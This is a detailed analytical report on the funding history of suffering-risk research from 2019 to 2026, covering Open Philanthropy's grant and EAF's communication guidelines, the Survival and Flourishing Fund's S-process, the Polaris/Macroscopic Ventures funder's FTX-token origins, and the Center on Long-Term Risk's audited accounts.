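One reader of the review objected that the exchange was lopsided. Classical utilitarians already regard astronomical suffering as terrible, so they concede little by mentioning it, while suffering-focused authors had to emphasize uncertainty about their own moral views and cite arguments against them. The reader suspected that the exchange could help reduce s-risks and still hurt anyone who wanted to promote suffering-focused ethics, and suggested that two separate organizations might be the best solution.

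Vollmer replied that both sets of guidelines asked authors to mention moral uncertainty, and that balanced arguments would be more convincing to effective altruists anyway. He said that most community feedback had been positive, and promised to reassess the guidelines after a year. The reader conceded that the arrangement might be fair, but still thought the two sides treated each other's concerns differently. They did, because Beckstead asked longtermists to discuss bad futures but did not specifically ask them to present the moral arguments for giving priority to suffering.

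Knutsson's essay got a mostly unfavourable reception on the EA Forum. In the thread *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them*, Peter Hurford called it "very reasonable" to have guidelines against encouraging people to end the world. He also criticized Knutsson for barely trying to verify his claims and for giving the people he accused no chance to respond. This criticism is fair for parts of the essay, and Knutsson had to correct a claim about ghostwriting. It applies less to the section on the grant, because Knutsson later questioned both organizations, neither of which answered, and the guidelines contain the passages he quoted.

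### What the documents support

EAF believed that the guidelines would make major funders more interested in s-risks, and it gave Open Philanthropy's grant as an example. This is the best evidence that the guidelines and the grant were connected, since EAF had no obvious reason to invent a connection. Open Philanthropy's explanation also suggests a connection, because it cited careful communication and shared objectives, which the guidelines were meant to promote.

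Knutsson asked Open Philanthropy, without success, whether Beckstead was acting only as a private person. The documents also suggest that he was not, since Open Philanthropy endorsed Beckstead's guidelines and anyone who wanted to share them further had to write to an Open Philanthropy address.

No document shows that Open Philanthropy made the guidelines a condition of the grant. The only evidence that it might have refused the grant without them is Knutsson's recollection of what he gathered from one conversation. But a formal condition may not have been necessary, because EAF was working closely with one of the grant's investigators and could presumably tell what he wanted. The guidelines most likely improved EAF's chances considerably, whether or not anyone told EAF so.

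EAF's managers probably also believed in the guidelines for their own sake. Tomasik had been arguing for cooperation with other value systems since at least 2014, and the managers thought much of the advice would be worth following even if other groups gave nothing in return. When a sincere belief and a financial incentive favor the same choice, it is very difficult to tell how much each contributed.

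Knutsson's word "censoring" is too strong for most of what he describes. EAF had no power over independent academics, it allowed private circulation, and Knutsson rejected the suggestion about his paper without any reported penalty. His criticism is most persuasive where EAF was paying the author, because a researcher cannot easily ignore a request from an employer or funder. The arrangement brought money and a larger audience to s-risk research, but it disadvantaged people who wanted to argue publicly that the future will be bad overall.

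Some other overlaps are weaker evidence. Beckstead and Zabel were both trustees of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which took over part of EAF's community building, but EAF had planned to hand over that work before it received the grant.

### Open Philanthropy's later record

A two-year grant awarded in July 2019 would have run out around the middle of 2021. Open Philanthropy made at least one more grant to EAF during that time, but it was not for s-risk research. That grant, which Open Philanthropy lists under April 2020 as part of its global health and development work, was $15,358 for research on potential policy interventions on development aid in Europe. EAF had recently succeeded in this field with a ballot initiative that led Zurich to raise its annual development budget from $3 million to $8 million.

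It is less clear whether Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, ever funded s-risk research again. The Center on Long-Term Risk still lists it as an institutional donor but gives no date or amount. This may refer only to the 2019 grant, since the Center began as a project of EAF. The Center's appeal for 2023 fits that reading, because the Center was then hoping for a grant from a large institutional funder. It would have needed one less urgently if Open Philanthropy had still been covering half of its costs.

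Open Philanthropy did not say in 2019 what would lead it to renew or end its support. Its staff stayed in contact with the Center. In 2022 the Center's researchers talked with some of them about topics such as acausal interactions and called the conversations fruitful. Lukas Finnveden, a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, wrote in a testimonial for the Center's appeal for 2023 that its focus areas seemed to him the most important ones for reducing future suffering. This was one analyst's opinion, not a funding decision, but if Open Philanthropy did stop funding s-risk research, it was probably not because its staff were unfamiliar with the work.

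## 2019 to 2026: Jaan Tallinn's grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund

In the second half of 2021, after Open Philanthropy's two-year grant would have run out, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) received a larger grant of $1,218,000 from Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn is an Estonian investor who made his fortune as a founding engineer of Skype and then by investing early in technology companies, including the AI developers DeepMind and Anthropic.

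Tallinn makes many of his grants through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which describes itself as a "virtual fund". It collects and evaluates applications, and donors decide where their money goes. SFF started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that Tallinn's donations had funded. Its stated concern is the long-term survival and flourishing of sentient life. S-risk reduction fits within that, but it competes for money with pandemic defense, longevity research and most work on AI safety, which also fit.

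### The S-process

SFF divides money using the S-process, short for "Simulation Process". Each round has a panel of evaluators, called Recommenders, whose membership changes regularly. For each application they assess, Recommenders specify a marginal utility function, which is their estimate of how much good each further dollar would do. The function normally falls as the grant grows, because an applicant spends its first dollars on its best plans. Recommenders then discuss the applications and revise their estimates.

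The funder specifies similar functions for the Recommenders, stating how valuable it would be to let each of them direct another dollar. A program uses all these functions to simulate the Recommenders taking turns giving small amounts to whichever applicant they value most at that point, until their money runs out. The funder can adjust the amounts afterwards.

Suppose two Recommenders, Ann and Ben, have $200,000 to divide between an s-risk group and an AI policy group. They score the value of each $100,000 on a common scale:

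| | S-risk group, first $100,000 | S-risk group, second $100,000 | Policy group, first $100,000 | Policy group, second $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 9 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Average | 4.5 | 2.5 | 8 | 6 |

If the funder followed the average scores, the policy group would get all the money, because even its second $100,000 scores 6, while the s-risk group's first $100,000 scores only 4.5. Under the S-process, if the funder trusts Ann and Ben equally, each directs $100,000. Ann gives hers to the s-risk group and Ben gives his to the policy group. Ben thinks the s-risk group is worthless, but he can't block Ann's grant.

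The s-risk group's grant depends as much on the funder's trust in Ann as on her enthusiasm. If the funder lets Ann direct only $20,000 and Ben $180,000, the grant falls from $100,000 to $20,000, even though nobody has changed their mind about the group's work.

SFF intends the process to favor applicants that at least one Recommender is excited about. This should help s-risk research, because it is easier to convince one Recommender than a majority. But the panel changes between rounds, so an applicant funded because of one Recommender can lose that support when the Recommender leaves.

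### The grants

The table lists the grants to s-risk groups that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended through the S-process. It also includes a grant to the Sentience Institute, which studies how people extend moral concern to animals and artificial minds. That work is at most adjacent to s-risk research. The round totals come mainly from the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*.

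| Round | Recipient | Donor | Amount | Round total | Share of round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, second half | CLR | Tallinn | $1,218,000 | $9.6 million | 12.7% |
| 2022, first half | Sentience Institute | Tallinn | $50,000 | $8.1 million | 0.6% |
| 2023, first half | CLR | Tallinn | $1,327,000 | $21 million | 6.3% |
| 2025 | CLR | Tallinn | $200,000 | $34.9 million | 0.6% |
| 2026, Main Round | CLR | Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz | $207,000 and $155,000 | $63.6 million | 0.6% |

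Tallinn's four grants to CLR total $2,952,000, nearly three times what Open Philanthropy gave the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) in 2019. All four were for general support. EAF's US affiliate received the first one on CLR's behalf, which affects how it appears in CLR's accounts. SFF lists no grants to the Center for Reducing Suffering or the Cooperative AI Foundation. It also lists none to CLR in the rounds missing from the table, but it doesn't publish rejected applications, so its records don't show whether CLR applied in those rounds.

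The table lists recommendations, and SFF warns that some may never become grants if they are difficult for the funder to complete. The table also excludes any gifts Tallinn made outside SFF's main processes.

A wider definition of the field would include Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, a group that tries to make AI models more compassionate. It received $457,000 from Tallinn and Moskovitz in 2026, more than CLR received. Preventing cruelty by AI systems could well reduce s-risks, but so could much other AI safety work, and counting all of it would make the category too broad to be useful.

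CLR's grants shrank relative to other recipients' between 2021 and 2025. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021), CLR had the second-largest grant among 17 recipients, more than twice the average. Its grant was the fourth-largest in the first half of 2023, and by 2025 it was about half the average.

The shares in the table exaggerate the decline somewhat, because SFF ran two rounds a year until 2023 and has since run one main round a year. CLR's share of SFF's grants for the whole year was about 6 percent in 2021, 3 percent in 2023 and 0.6 percent in 2025, which is still a tenfold drop. The share fell both because SFF gave out far more money and because CLR received less.

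### Why the 2025 grant was small

SFF has not explained any of these grants. Its announcements only describe the process and list the amounts. Because Tallinn can adjust the results, it is impossible to tell whether an amount reflects his own view or the panel's. Recommenders may publish their own inputs, but one Recommender's comments would explain only part of a grant.

According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve Recommenders worked in three tracks, with six in the Main Track and three each in the Freedom and Fairness Tracks. The Main and Fairness Tracks gave CLR nothing, and the Freedom Track gave it $83,000. The remaining $117,000 came from a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated panelist that averages all the Recommenders' functions and gives each Recommender equal influence.

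More than half of CLR's grant came through the averaging device, which directed only about a tenth of the round's money. This can happen when Recommenders disagree about the best applicant but agree about the second best. If Ann scores three applicants 10, 8 and 2, and Ben scores them 2, 8 and 10, each gives to a different favorite, but the second applicant has the highest average. CLR may have had moderate support from several Recommenders who preferred to spend their own shares elsewhere. Because the average ignores Tallinn's weights, CLR could also have had one strong supporter whom he trusted with little money.

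The zeros are weaker evidence of rejection than they seem. SFF guarantees consideration to applicants that first win a Speculation Grant, a smaller and faster award. It lists none for CLR in 2025, so some Recommenders may not have looked closely at CLR's application. Recommenders could also publicly disown grants they objected to, and did so for two other recipients but not for CLR.

A larger budget at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) would have given CLR little or no additional money. After the round, SFF simulated adding $5 million or $15 million to its budget, and *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) does not list CLR among the beneficiaries. The list omits increases that were below both $100,000 and 10 percent of an applicant's basic request, so CLR might have gained a small amount.

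This could mean that the Recommenders saw little value in giving CLR more, or that CLR had asked for only $200,000. The two uneven parts of its grant add up to exactly that sum, and other applicants also received round totals, such as $750,000 for the forecasting platform Metaculus. So many round totals would be unlikely unless some applicants had reached a ceiling, which may have been the amount they requested. SFF does not publish the requests, so it is impossible to say whether the Recommenders had become less interested in s-risk research or had given CLR the full, modest amount it asked for.

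### A second donor in 2026

Moskovitz's $155,000 is the only money for CLR in SFF's list that did not come from Tallinn. Other donors took part in earlier rounds, including the 2021 one, but none of them funded CLR. Moskovitz is one of the main funders of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so if SFF's recommendation went through, the money behind Open Philanthropy returned to s-risk research in 2026. But SFF names Moskovitz himself as the source, so the grant is weak evidence of what Coefficient Giving's staff think of the field.

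Measures of funding concentration should count Tallinn and Moskovitz separately here, even though both gave through SFF. Tallinn supplied 57 percent of CLR's 2026 grant and Moskovitz 43 percent, so the sum of their squared shares is 0.57² + 0.43² = 0.51, equivalent to almost two equal funders. But they are less independent than two separate funders would be, because they gave through the same round and presumably relied on the same Recommenders. CLR could lose both contributions if one panel judged it unfavorably.

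Tallinn's money may also reach CLR indirectly. The Foresight Institute supported CLR's research on spiteful AI models, and it received $175,000 from Tallinn through SFF in 2025. The share of Foresight's support for CLR that came from Tallinn is unknown.

### Planning salaries

CLR's largest grant through SFF was more than six times its smallest. If a researcher costs $100,000 a year, including overheads, the 2023 grant would pay 13 researchers for a year and the 2025 grant would pay two. At CLR's 2024 spending rate, the 2023 grant would last about five months and the 2025 grant less than one month.

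The grants from 2021 to 2026 average about $518,000 a year, enough for five researchers at that price. Nobody could have known this in 2021, but a charity that did could have hired five people and saved enough from the large grants to keep them employed through the years with little or no funding. After the 2023 grant, CLR had received more than $1.2 million in two of the previous four rounds and might reasonably have expected similar grants to follow, but it got nothing more from SFF until 2025.

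Forecasting the size of a round would not have helped much either. SFF expected to distribute between $10 million and $20 million in 2025 and distributed $34.9 million. In 2026 it expected to distribute at most $28 million in the Main Round and distributed more than twice that. CLR did not benefit from the growth in 2025, and in 2026 its grant rose only in proportion to the total.

The timing makes planning even harder. There is one main round a year, so a rejected applicant has to wait about twelve months to try again, which is as long as the runway CLR has aimed for. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, applications for the 2026 rounds closed between April and July, with results due between September and November. A charity whose reserves are running low in spring may have to decide whether to renew contracts before it knows the result.

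In 2026, Oliver Habryka, a Recommender in the 2021 round, announced Lightcone Commons, a new fund that may shorten the wait. It uses the S-process but aims to run it four times a year, and it scheduled its first results for two months after the application deadline. A rejected group could apply again the next quarter, but it would be asking some of the same people for money, because the fund's first donors include Tallinn and Moskovitz.

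## 2019 to 2026: Polaris Ventures, now Macroscopic Ventures

The Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), later called Polaris Ventures and now Macroscopic Ventures, started in 2019, the year Open Philanthropy made its grant and SFF first gave money. Unlike those two funders, it came out of EAF's circle. Its co-founder Ruairi Donnelly had been executive director of Raising for Effective Giving (REG), EAF's fundraising project among poker players. By 2019 Donnelly was working in cryptocurrency, as one of the first employees of the trading firm Alameda Research and then as chief of staff of FTX, the exchange Sam Bankman-Fried launched that year.

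In 2018, EAF spent about 100 hours looking for donors in the blockchain community and did not find a major one. A year later, the cryptocurrency money came from someone who already knew EAF well and had taken a job in the industry. This was earning to give, the strategy Tomasik had argued for, but with far more money than a software engineer's salary would have provided.

CERR became Polaris Ventures in July 2022 and was using the name Macroscopic Ventures by early 2025. The first change cannot have been meant to shed the funder's association with FTX, because it came four months before FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. The second may have had that purpose, although it came about two years after the press reported the connection, which seems late. Because of these changes, a charity with gifts from CERR in 2021, Polaris in 2023 and Macroscopic in 2025 would seem to have three funders when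 it had one.

### Shared staff and advice

Stefan Torges and Jonas Vollmer, both former executive directors of EAF, later worked for this funder. Torges was its managing director and oversaw more than $20 million in AI safety grants, according to *Stefan Torges*, a staff profile at Forethought, the research organization where Torges now works. Torges had also launched CLR's fellowship program. Vollmer worked on investments. In April 2025, the blog Astral Codex Ten called Vollmer "a VC [venture capitalist] at Macroscopic Ventures", in a passage preserved on the archive page *Jonas Vollmer*. Vollmer previously ran both CLR and EA Funds, according to Vollmer's EA Forum biography, also titled *Jonas Vollmer*.

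At least three former leaders of EAF or CLR, including Jesse Clifton of CLR, have worked for Macroscopic. Donnelly resigned from FTX and Alameda to concentrate on the charity, according to the cryptocurrency news site CryptoSlate. Daniel Kestenholz was the chief operating officer in 2025.

CLR also advised the funder, CERR, on how to spend its money. *CLR's Annual Report 2021* says that this advising had started as planned, and describes CERR as a new nonprofit. CLR's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* says that its advice had contributed to the growth of cooperative AI as a field. CLR was itself doing research in that field, and had a paper on it accepted at two workshops of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

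CLR helped Polaris Ventures choose grants, whereas its discussions with Open Philanthropy were about what CLR's own researchers should say in public. After talking to Open Philanthropy's staff, CLR extended its commitment to the communication guidelines until at least the end of 2022.

There are good reasons for such close ties, since s-risk research is a small field and people who have run an organization in it can judge an application without first being persuaded that the subject makes sense. But the ties also make the funder's support weaker evidence of a project's merit. If Open Philanthropy or an SFF Recommender chose to fund CLR, that was at least partly an outsider's judgment. A grant from Macroscopic may be just as well reasoned, but it comes from people who had already committed much of their careers to the same approach.

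### Donnelly's salary in tokens

FTX had its own digital currency, FTT, for use on the exchange. In 2019 it let early employees buy FTT for 5 cents a token, a few weeks before public trading opened at $1. Donnelly asked FTX to convert $562,000 of salary into tokens at that price:

$562,000 ÷ $0.05 = 11.24 million tokens

At the opening price, the tokens were worth about $11.2 million, twenty times the salary Donnelly gave up. FTX sent them to CERR at Donnelly's request, and CERR made millions of dollars by selling tokens in 2019 and 2020, while Donnelly still worked at FTX.

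The Wall Street Journal reported these facts in February 2023, citing Donnelly's lawyer, the foundation's financial statements and people familiar with the matter. The American Bankruptcy Institute reproduces the article's opening under the title *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*. CryptoPotato, another cryptocurrency news site, reports, citing the same article, that most of Polaris's wealth came from the transfer of FTT.

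CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec’s charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds* (2023) is a less reliable second-hand account. It reports that the charity sold the tokens at $1 and made $150 million, but 11.24 million tokens at $1 would bring in only $11.24 million. Making $150 million would require an average price above $13. The article later gives $150 million as Polaris's total assets, which is much more plausible.

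Donnelly's lawyer, Jason Halperin, told the Journal that Donnelly had done nothing wrong and that nobody had accused him of misconduct. Halperin said the tokens were Donnelly's unpaid wages and "were not FTX's funds". Halperin's firm, Mintz, published the response in *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*. Mintz's version of the Journal's headline uses "Employee" where the bankruptcy institute's uses "Insider". The milder word fits the lawyer's account better, since "insider" could suggest that Donnelly traded on secret information, and the reported facts amount only to a staff discount.

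### The claims after FTX's bankruptcy

FTX's failure froze about $30 million that Polaris had in an account on the exchange, so Polaris was one of the many customers waiting for their money. It had also received tokens from FTX, and the people running the bankrupt company were trying to recover donations.

By February 2023 Donnelly was trying to sell the rights to the frozen account for a fraction of its value. CryptoSlate also describes a motion asking the court to release the money, but that motion may not have existed. The only supposed filing it quotes is Halperin's statement, which Mintz presents as a comment to the Journal.

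Whether FTX's estate could demand the tokens back depends largely on who owned them in 2019. If they were wages that Donnelly had earned and chose to give away, Donnelly was the donor, but if FTX gave them away itself, they look more like the other donations that the estate wanted returned. Donnelly's lawyer called them unpaid wages, while the foundation's financial statements recorded a grant from FTX. Both descriptions can be true, since an employer can pay a charity directly on an employee's instructions. Because of the discount, a creditor might also argue that FTX had handed over something worth far more than the $562,000 in salary that Donnelly gave up.

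No news report has described a settlement between Polaris and the estate. This is only weak evidence that there was none, because the estate often recovered money without going to court. *FTX Examiner Report*, an EA Forum post about a bankruptcy examiner's findings, reports that the estate recovered about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without litigation. The post adds, from its author's own knowledge, that many recipients of less than $50,000 had received letters asking for the money back. Since the estate pursued such small sums, it probably also looked at a transfer of 11 million tokens, and it may have decided that it had no claim.

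### Rising and falling assets

The edit history of the EA Forum's wiki entry shows several estimates of the funder's wealth and the dates when editors added them. The last row in the table comes from CryptoSlate's summary of the Journal's article.

| Date | Reported assets | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 | $45 million | Equity |
| Late May 2021 | $350 million | Mostly illiquid |
| September 2021 | $550 million | Mostly illiquid |
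| July 2022 | $200 million | |
| February 2023 | $150 million | About $30 million in the frozen FTX account |

Even the earliest figure was very large for this field, enough to fund EAF's work for 45 years at its 2020 budget. The assets then grew about twelvefold in less than a year. "Illiquid" means the owner cannot quickly sell the assets at their stated value, so CERR never had $550 million to spend.

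The entry does not list the assets. FTT is the most likely source of much of the increase. At a total of $550 million, 11.24 million tokens would be worth about $49 each, and FTT traded above that price for part of September 2021. But CERR had already sold some of its tokens, so it must also have owned other assets if the estimate was right. Shares in the AI developer Anthropic cannot explain the increase up to May 2021, because Anthropic's first investment round raised only $124 million in total, according to a TechCrunch article quoted by the job site Simplify.

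By July 2022 the reported value had fallen by 64 percent. FTX did not fail until four months later, but cryptocurrency prices in general had already dropped sharply that year. Grants can explain very little of the fall, since the two large commitments CERR announced in 2021 came to $18 million.

FTT lost most of its value in November 2022, yet the figure for February 2023 is only a quarter lower than the one for July 2022. If both figures are about right, Polaris held most of its wealth in assets other than FTT by the summer of 2022. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different sources and shares in private companies have no daily market price. The $150 million may also count the frozen account at its full value. Without that account, Polaris had about $120 million.

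Its grantees could not easily have planned for such changes. That winter the Center on Long-Term Risk cut its 2023 budget by 30 percent because of a shortfall it attributed to "recent events".

### Cooperative AI

CERR's largest known commitment was $15 million in May 2021 to create the Cooperative AI Foundation. Cooperative AI covers, for example, AI systems that negotiate for different companies or governments. CLR is interested in the field because powerful systems could threaten each other and carry out the threats. The foundation planned to award grants and scholarships and organize workshops and seminars, according to EA Forum's *Cooperative AI Foundation*.

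In September 2021 CERR, which also supported the field through a specialized grantmaker, committed another $3 million to Carnegie Mellon University to help establish the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab under the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. A university lab can train doctoral students and hire academics who would not apply to an organization devoted to s-risks.

The two commitments, $18 million in total, seemed easily affordable in September 2021, when they came to 3 percent of CERR's assets. The same amount would have been 9 percent in July 2022 and 12 percent in February 2023, though some of the money may already have been paid out by then.

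Macroscopic's $3.0 million for 2024 suggests that the foundation receives its $15 million in yearly payments, although the wiki entry calls the sum an endowment, which usually means capital an organization already owns and can invest. If so, the foundation would have been exposed to any change in Polaris's wealth after 2021. It still got its money in 2024, so the funder seems to have kept its promise through the crash.

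The 2024 payment was nearly all of the foundation's income that year. At $3 million a year, $15 million lasts five years, so a foundation that began in 2021 would need a new promise from Macroscopic or other backers in the second half of the decade.

The foundation has begun to find other funders through the $10 million call for research that it launched with Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and ARIA. If the four contributed equally, three quarters of the money would come from organizations with no history of funding s-risk work. Even with several large funders supporting cooperative AI research, the foundation itself might still depend on Macroscopic for its income, because partners in a joint call can pay researchers directly.

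The foundation's wider purpose probably made these partners easier to find. Google DeepMind can want AI agents that cooperate well for commercial reasons, and a government agency can want them for public safety, without either having to believe that preventing extreme suffering is a top moral priority.

### CLR and AI welfare

The EA Forum lists CLR among the funder's past grantees but gives no amount or year. It also lists the Institute for Law and AI, whose subject is much closer to ordinary AI policy, and New York University's Mind, Ethics, and Policy Program.

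The university program studies AI welfare, including whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally, and how people should treat them if so. In May 2024 it announced a $6 million endowment. The funder may have given part of this, but the EA Forum entry does not list each donor's share. Granted AI, a search engine for grants, also lists Eleos AI, a nonprofit that specializes in AI welfare, and Rethink Priorities, which received the EAF Fund's first grant in 2018.

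AI welfare research overlaps with s-risk research because of incidental s-risks. Software is easy to copy, so if some AI systems can suffer, a profitable system that suffers could exist in enormous numbers. Research on which systems can suffer would help people notice the problem early. But someone can support the same research out of concern for the AI systems of the next few years, without any view about astronomical suffering. Counting all of Macroscopic's AI welfare grants as s-risk funding would therefore overstate the field's income.

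### The investment in Anthropic

The funder also makes investments, the best known of which are in Anthropic's first two large funding rounds. The Series A raised $124 million in 2021, and the Series B raised $580 million in April 2022. Both rounds came before the funder changed its name in July 2022, so it invested as CERR. According to CryptoSlate, the money came from the capital that began with Donnelly's tokens.

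The size of the investment is not public. Astral Codex Ten called the investment a "more practical form of successful AI forecasting" and put Anthropic's value at $60 billion in the spring of 2025. At that valuation, a 0.1 percent stake would have been worth $60 million, or 40 percent of the Journal's estimate of Polaris's total assets in 2023.

An early investor's holding tends to grow more slowly than the company's value, because a company usually issues new shares when it raises money, which makes each existing share a smaller part of the company. If a company became ten times as valuable while new shares reduced an investor's stake from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, the holding would be worth eight times as much.

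It is unknown whether Macroscopic still owns any Anthropic shares. The EA Forum entry lists the two rounds under "past investments", which could mean either that Macroscopic bought the shares in the past or that it has since sold them.

If Macroscopic kept its Anthropic shares, Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave them a public price and many potential buyers, which could make it easier to sell them to fund grants. Macroscopic may have to wait, since companies going public commonly bar early investors from selling for several months. Its trustees would also have to decide how fast to sell. Selling early would protect grantees from a fall in the price, but could leave them with less money if Anthropic keeps growing.

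The holding may also link Macroscopic's budget to that of Jaan Tallinn, another s-risk funder and early Anthropic investor. The two make separate decisions, and the Herfindahl index would count them as independent sources, but a collapse in Anthropic's share price could make both poorer at once. Polaris's grantees faced a similar risk in 2022 from a fall in cryptocurrency prices.

Macroscopic may also have a conflict of interest. It funds research on AI governance and AI welfare, and some conclusions in those fields could be expensive for AI companies. If researchers found that a developer had to stop using its models in certain ways, a funder that owned shares in the developer would lose money. There is no evidence that this has affected a grant, but Macroscopic could make the concern easier to assess by publishing its holdings.

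### The funder's growth and stated aims

Macroscopic's giving has grown quickly. Granted AI puts its grants at about $10 million in 2024, and the EA Forum puts them at about $30 million in 2025. The 2025 figure may be somewhat high. Macroscopic Ventures' *Operations Manager*, a job advertisement, says that the organization had allocated $30 million for 2025 to grants and "impact investing" (investments meant to do good as well as earn a return) combined. If some of that money went into companies, grants came to less than $30 million, unless Macroscopic spent more than it had planned.

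Macroscopic's later advertisement, *Operations Manager, Finance and Compliance*, gives a much larger figure. It describes a team of 14 that was deploying up to $100 million "this year", probably 2026, and expected to deploy significantly more in later years. This figure is a maximum and again covers both grants and investments. Granted AI overstates it by describing a plan to distribute up to $100 million in grants.

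The first of the two advertisements offered $85,000 to $100,000 a year for one person to handle grants, payments, contracts, visas and computers. The second offered $130,000 to $200,000 for finance and compliance alone, including "novel regulatory questions around AI-related investments". Investing has evidently become a large enough part of the organization's work to need its own specialist.

The funder's stated aims have broadened too. In 2021 and 2022, CERR said its mission was to improve the quality of life of future generations. According to the EA Forum, its fields included decision theory, game theory, population ethics, and peace and conflict studies. Several of these were also interests of EAF and CLR. Macroscopic's 2025 list was more practical and included limiting who can obtain large amounts of computing power and protecting AI systems from theft, both as ways to keep AI away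 from malevolent or fanatical people. The later advertisement adds animal welfare as a separate area.

Macroscopic rarely presents any of this as s-risk reduction. Its profile on the job site Idealist mentions fanatical ideologies, malevolent actors, cooperative AI and "a future guided by reason and compassion", but does not use the term. In an advertisement for an operations manager, however, Macroscopic asks for people who share its values, which it names as "suffering-focused ethics and longtermism". These correspond to two of the three premises in the usual argument for working on s-risks.

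The intellectual connection is also clear from *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, which the EA Forum entry recommends as further reading. David Althaus, a former EAF board member, and Tobias Baumann of the Center for Reducing Suffering wrote the essay about malevolent actors, a standard source of agential s-risks.

The wording may be a legacy of EAF's communication guidelines, which Vollmer and Torges helped write before working for the funder. A simpler explanation is that "s-risk" no longer describes everything Macroscopic funds, particularly its work on animals. Both explanations could be true, and the broader language also makes it easier to work with grantees who have never accepted the case for s-risk research.

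Macroscopic could apparently afford to pay all of CLR's costs every year, since a budget of $100 million would cover CLR's 2024 spending more than thirty times over. But CLR has to compete for the money with university programs, policy institutes, animal charities and private companies, so it will not necessarily receive more if Macroscopic gets richer.

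## 2021 to 2026: what the accounts of the Center on Long-Term Risk and smaller groups show

In the winter of 2022, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) told donors that "recent events" had left it short of money. It had already cut its original 2023 budget by 30 percent, and its staff had taken voluntary pay cuts. These and other savings extended its runway to six months.

CLR set three fundraising goals. With $750,000 it could extend its runway to nine months. With $2,170,000 it could reach twelve months and reverse some of the cuts, and with $3,180,000 it could reach fifteen months and slightly enlarge the team. One reader asked whether a gift of $1,000 would be wasted if CLR missed its goals. CLR answered that it might have to shrink if it missed even the lowest goal, but insolvency in the short term was very unlikely.

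### The cause of the shortfall

CLR did not say which events it meant. It most likely meant the bankruptcy of FTX that November, which froze about $30 million belonging to Polaris Ventures. Polaris was one of CLR's funders, and its co-founder, Ruairi Donnelly, chaired CLR's board. The most likely explanation is that Polaris delayed or reduced its support. CLR also expected its prospects to become clearer within a few months, which makes sense if a funder was waiting to learn how much of its money it could use.

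Polaris probably had enough money to pay. It reportedly still had about $150 million in February 2023, and CLR spent less than 2 percent of that amount that year. But much of the $150 million may have been in assets that were hard to sell, and Polaris may have kept cash back in case FTX's creditors made a claim. Other donors could have lost money in the same crash. CLR has never named the funder or funders behind the shortfall, so Polaris's role is an inference.

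The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had also made itself more vulnerable by spending heavily on a new London office. Its first audited accounts, for July 2021 to December 2022, show that building improvements cost £567,354. CLR ended 2022 with reserves of £1.65 million, but about a third of that was office improvements and equipment, which it could not use to pay salaries. It had £914,356 in the bank. At CLR's 2022 rate of spending, the money spent on the building would have lasted another four months.

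The crisis passed quickly. The Center on Long-Term Risk had budgeted for £2.06 million of income in 2023 and received £3.04 million. It ended the year with a surplus of £1,035,592 and more than twice as much cash as a year earlier.

CLR had hoped to win a grant from a large institutional funder in the first half of 2023. During those months, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended Jaan Tallinn's second large grant, worth about £1.06 million at $1.25 to the pound. That was almost the same as the surplus, so if the whole grant arrived in 2023, CLR would have roughly broken even without it.

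### Income, spending and reserves

The table comes from CLR's audited accounts. Office costs include rent, maintenance, depreciation of building improvements and, in 2024, the expected cost of repairs to the old premises.

| | July 2021 to December 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £3,375,081 | £3,043,328 | £2,310,362 |
| Spending | £1,720,947 | £2,007,736 | £2,355,759 |
| Surplus or deficit | £1,654,134 | £1,035,592 | −£45,397 |
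| Reserves at the end | £1,654,134 | £2,689,726 | £2,644,329 |
| Cash at the end | £914,356 | £2,070,934 | £2,520,823 |
| Staff costs | £881,977 | £937,419 | £856,649 |
| Office costs | £267,259 | £720,757 | £973,956 |
| Average staff | 9 (15 people) | 13 | 17 |

The first column covers almost 18 months, but CLR took over its research project and equipment from the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) only at the end of 2021. Most of the spending therefore belongs to 2022, and CLR's trustees treated it as a single year's spending when they set their reserves target. The income is harder to compare with that of later years, because a new charity starts with no reserves and EAF may have handed over money that donors had given for the project in earlier years.

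The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)'s income fell by 24 percent in 2024 while its spending rose by 17 percent. Most of the increase in spending came from the cost of its office. CLR had decided to leave the office at the end of 2024, so it had to write off improvements it had made there within about three years of making them. In its 2023 accounts, CLR expected no other significant costs from the move, but a year later it set aside £115,000 for repairs it expected to owe on the old premises.

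In 2024 CLR spent more on its office than on its staff. Excluding office costs and grants to outside researchers, it spent £1.25 million in 2023 and £1.24 million in 2024, so its spending on its own work did not grow.

The deficit is also misleading, because CLR's cash grew by almost £450,000 in 2024, to more than it had held at the end of either earlier period. The write-off counted as spending that year, although CLR had paid the builders earlier, and CLR had not yet paid for the repairs.

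CLR first reported an average of 15 employees for 2022, counting full-time and part-time employees equally. It later restated this as 9 by counting part-time employees in proportion to their hours. The same method gives 13 for 2023 and 17 for 2024, so the average rose in both years. Using the original figure for 2022 would wrongly suggest a fall in 2023.

The rise to 17 staff is weak evidence of growth. Staff costs fell by 9 percent in 2024, and the number of employees earning at least £60,000 fell from nine to five. If the figure of 17 is right, the average cost per person dropped from about £74,000 to £50,000. CLR may have employed more junior or temporary people. Its ten summer fellows can explain only part of the rise, since ten people working for two months add up to fewer than two full-time employees.

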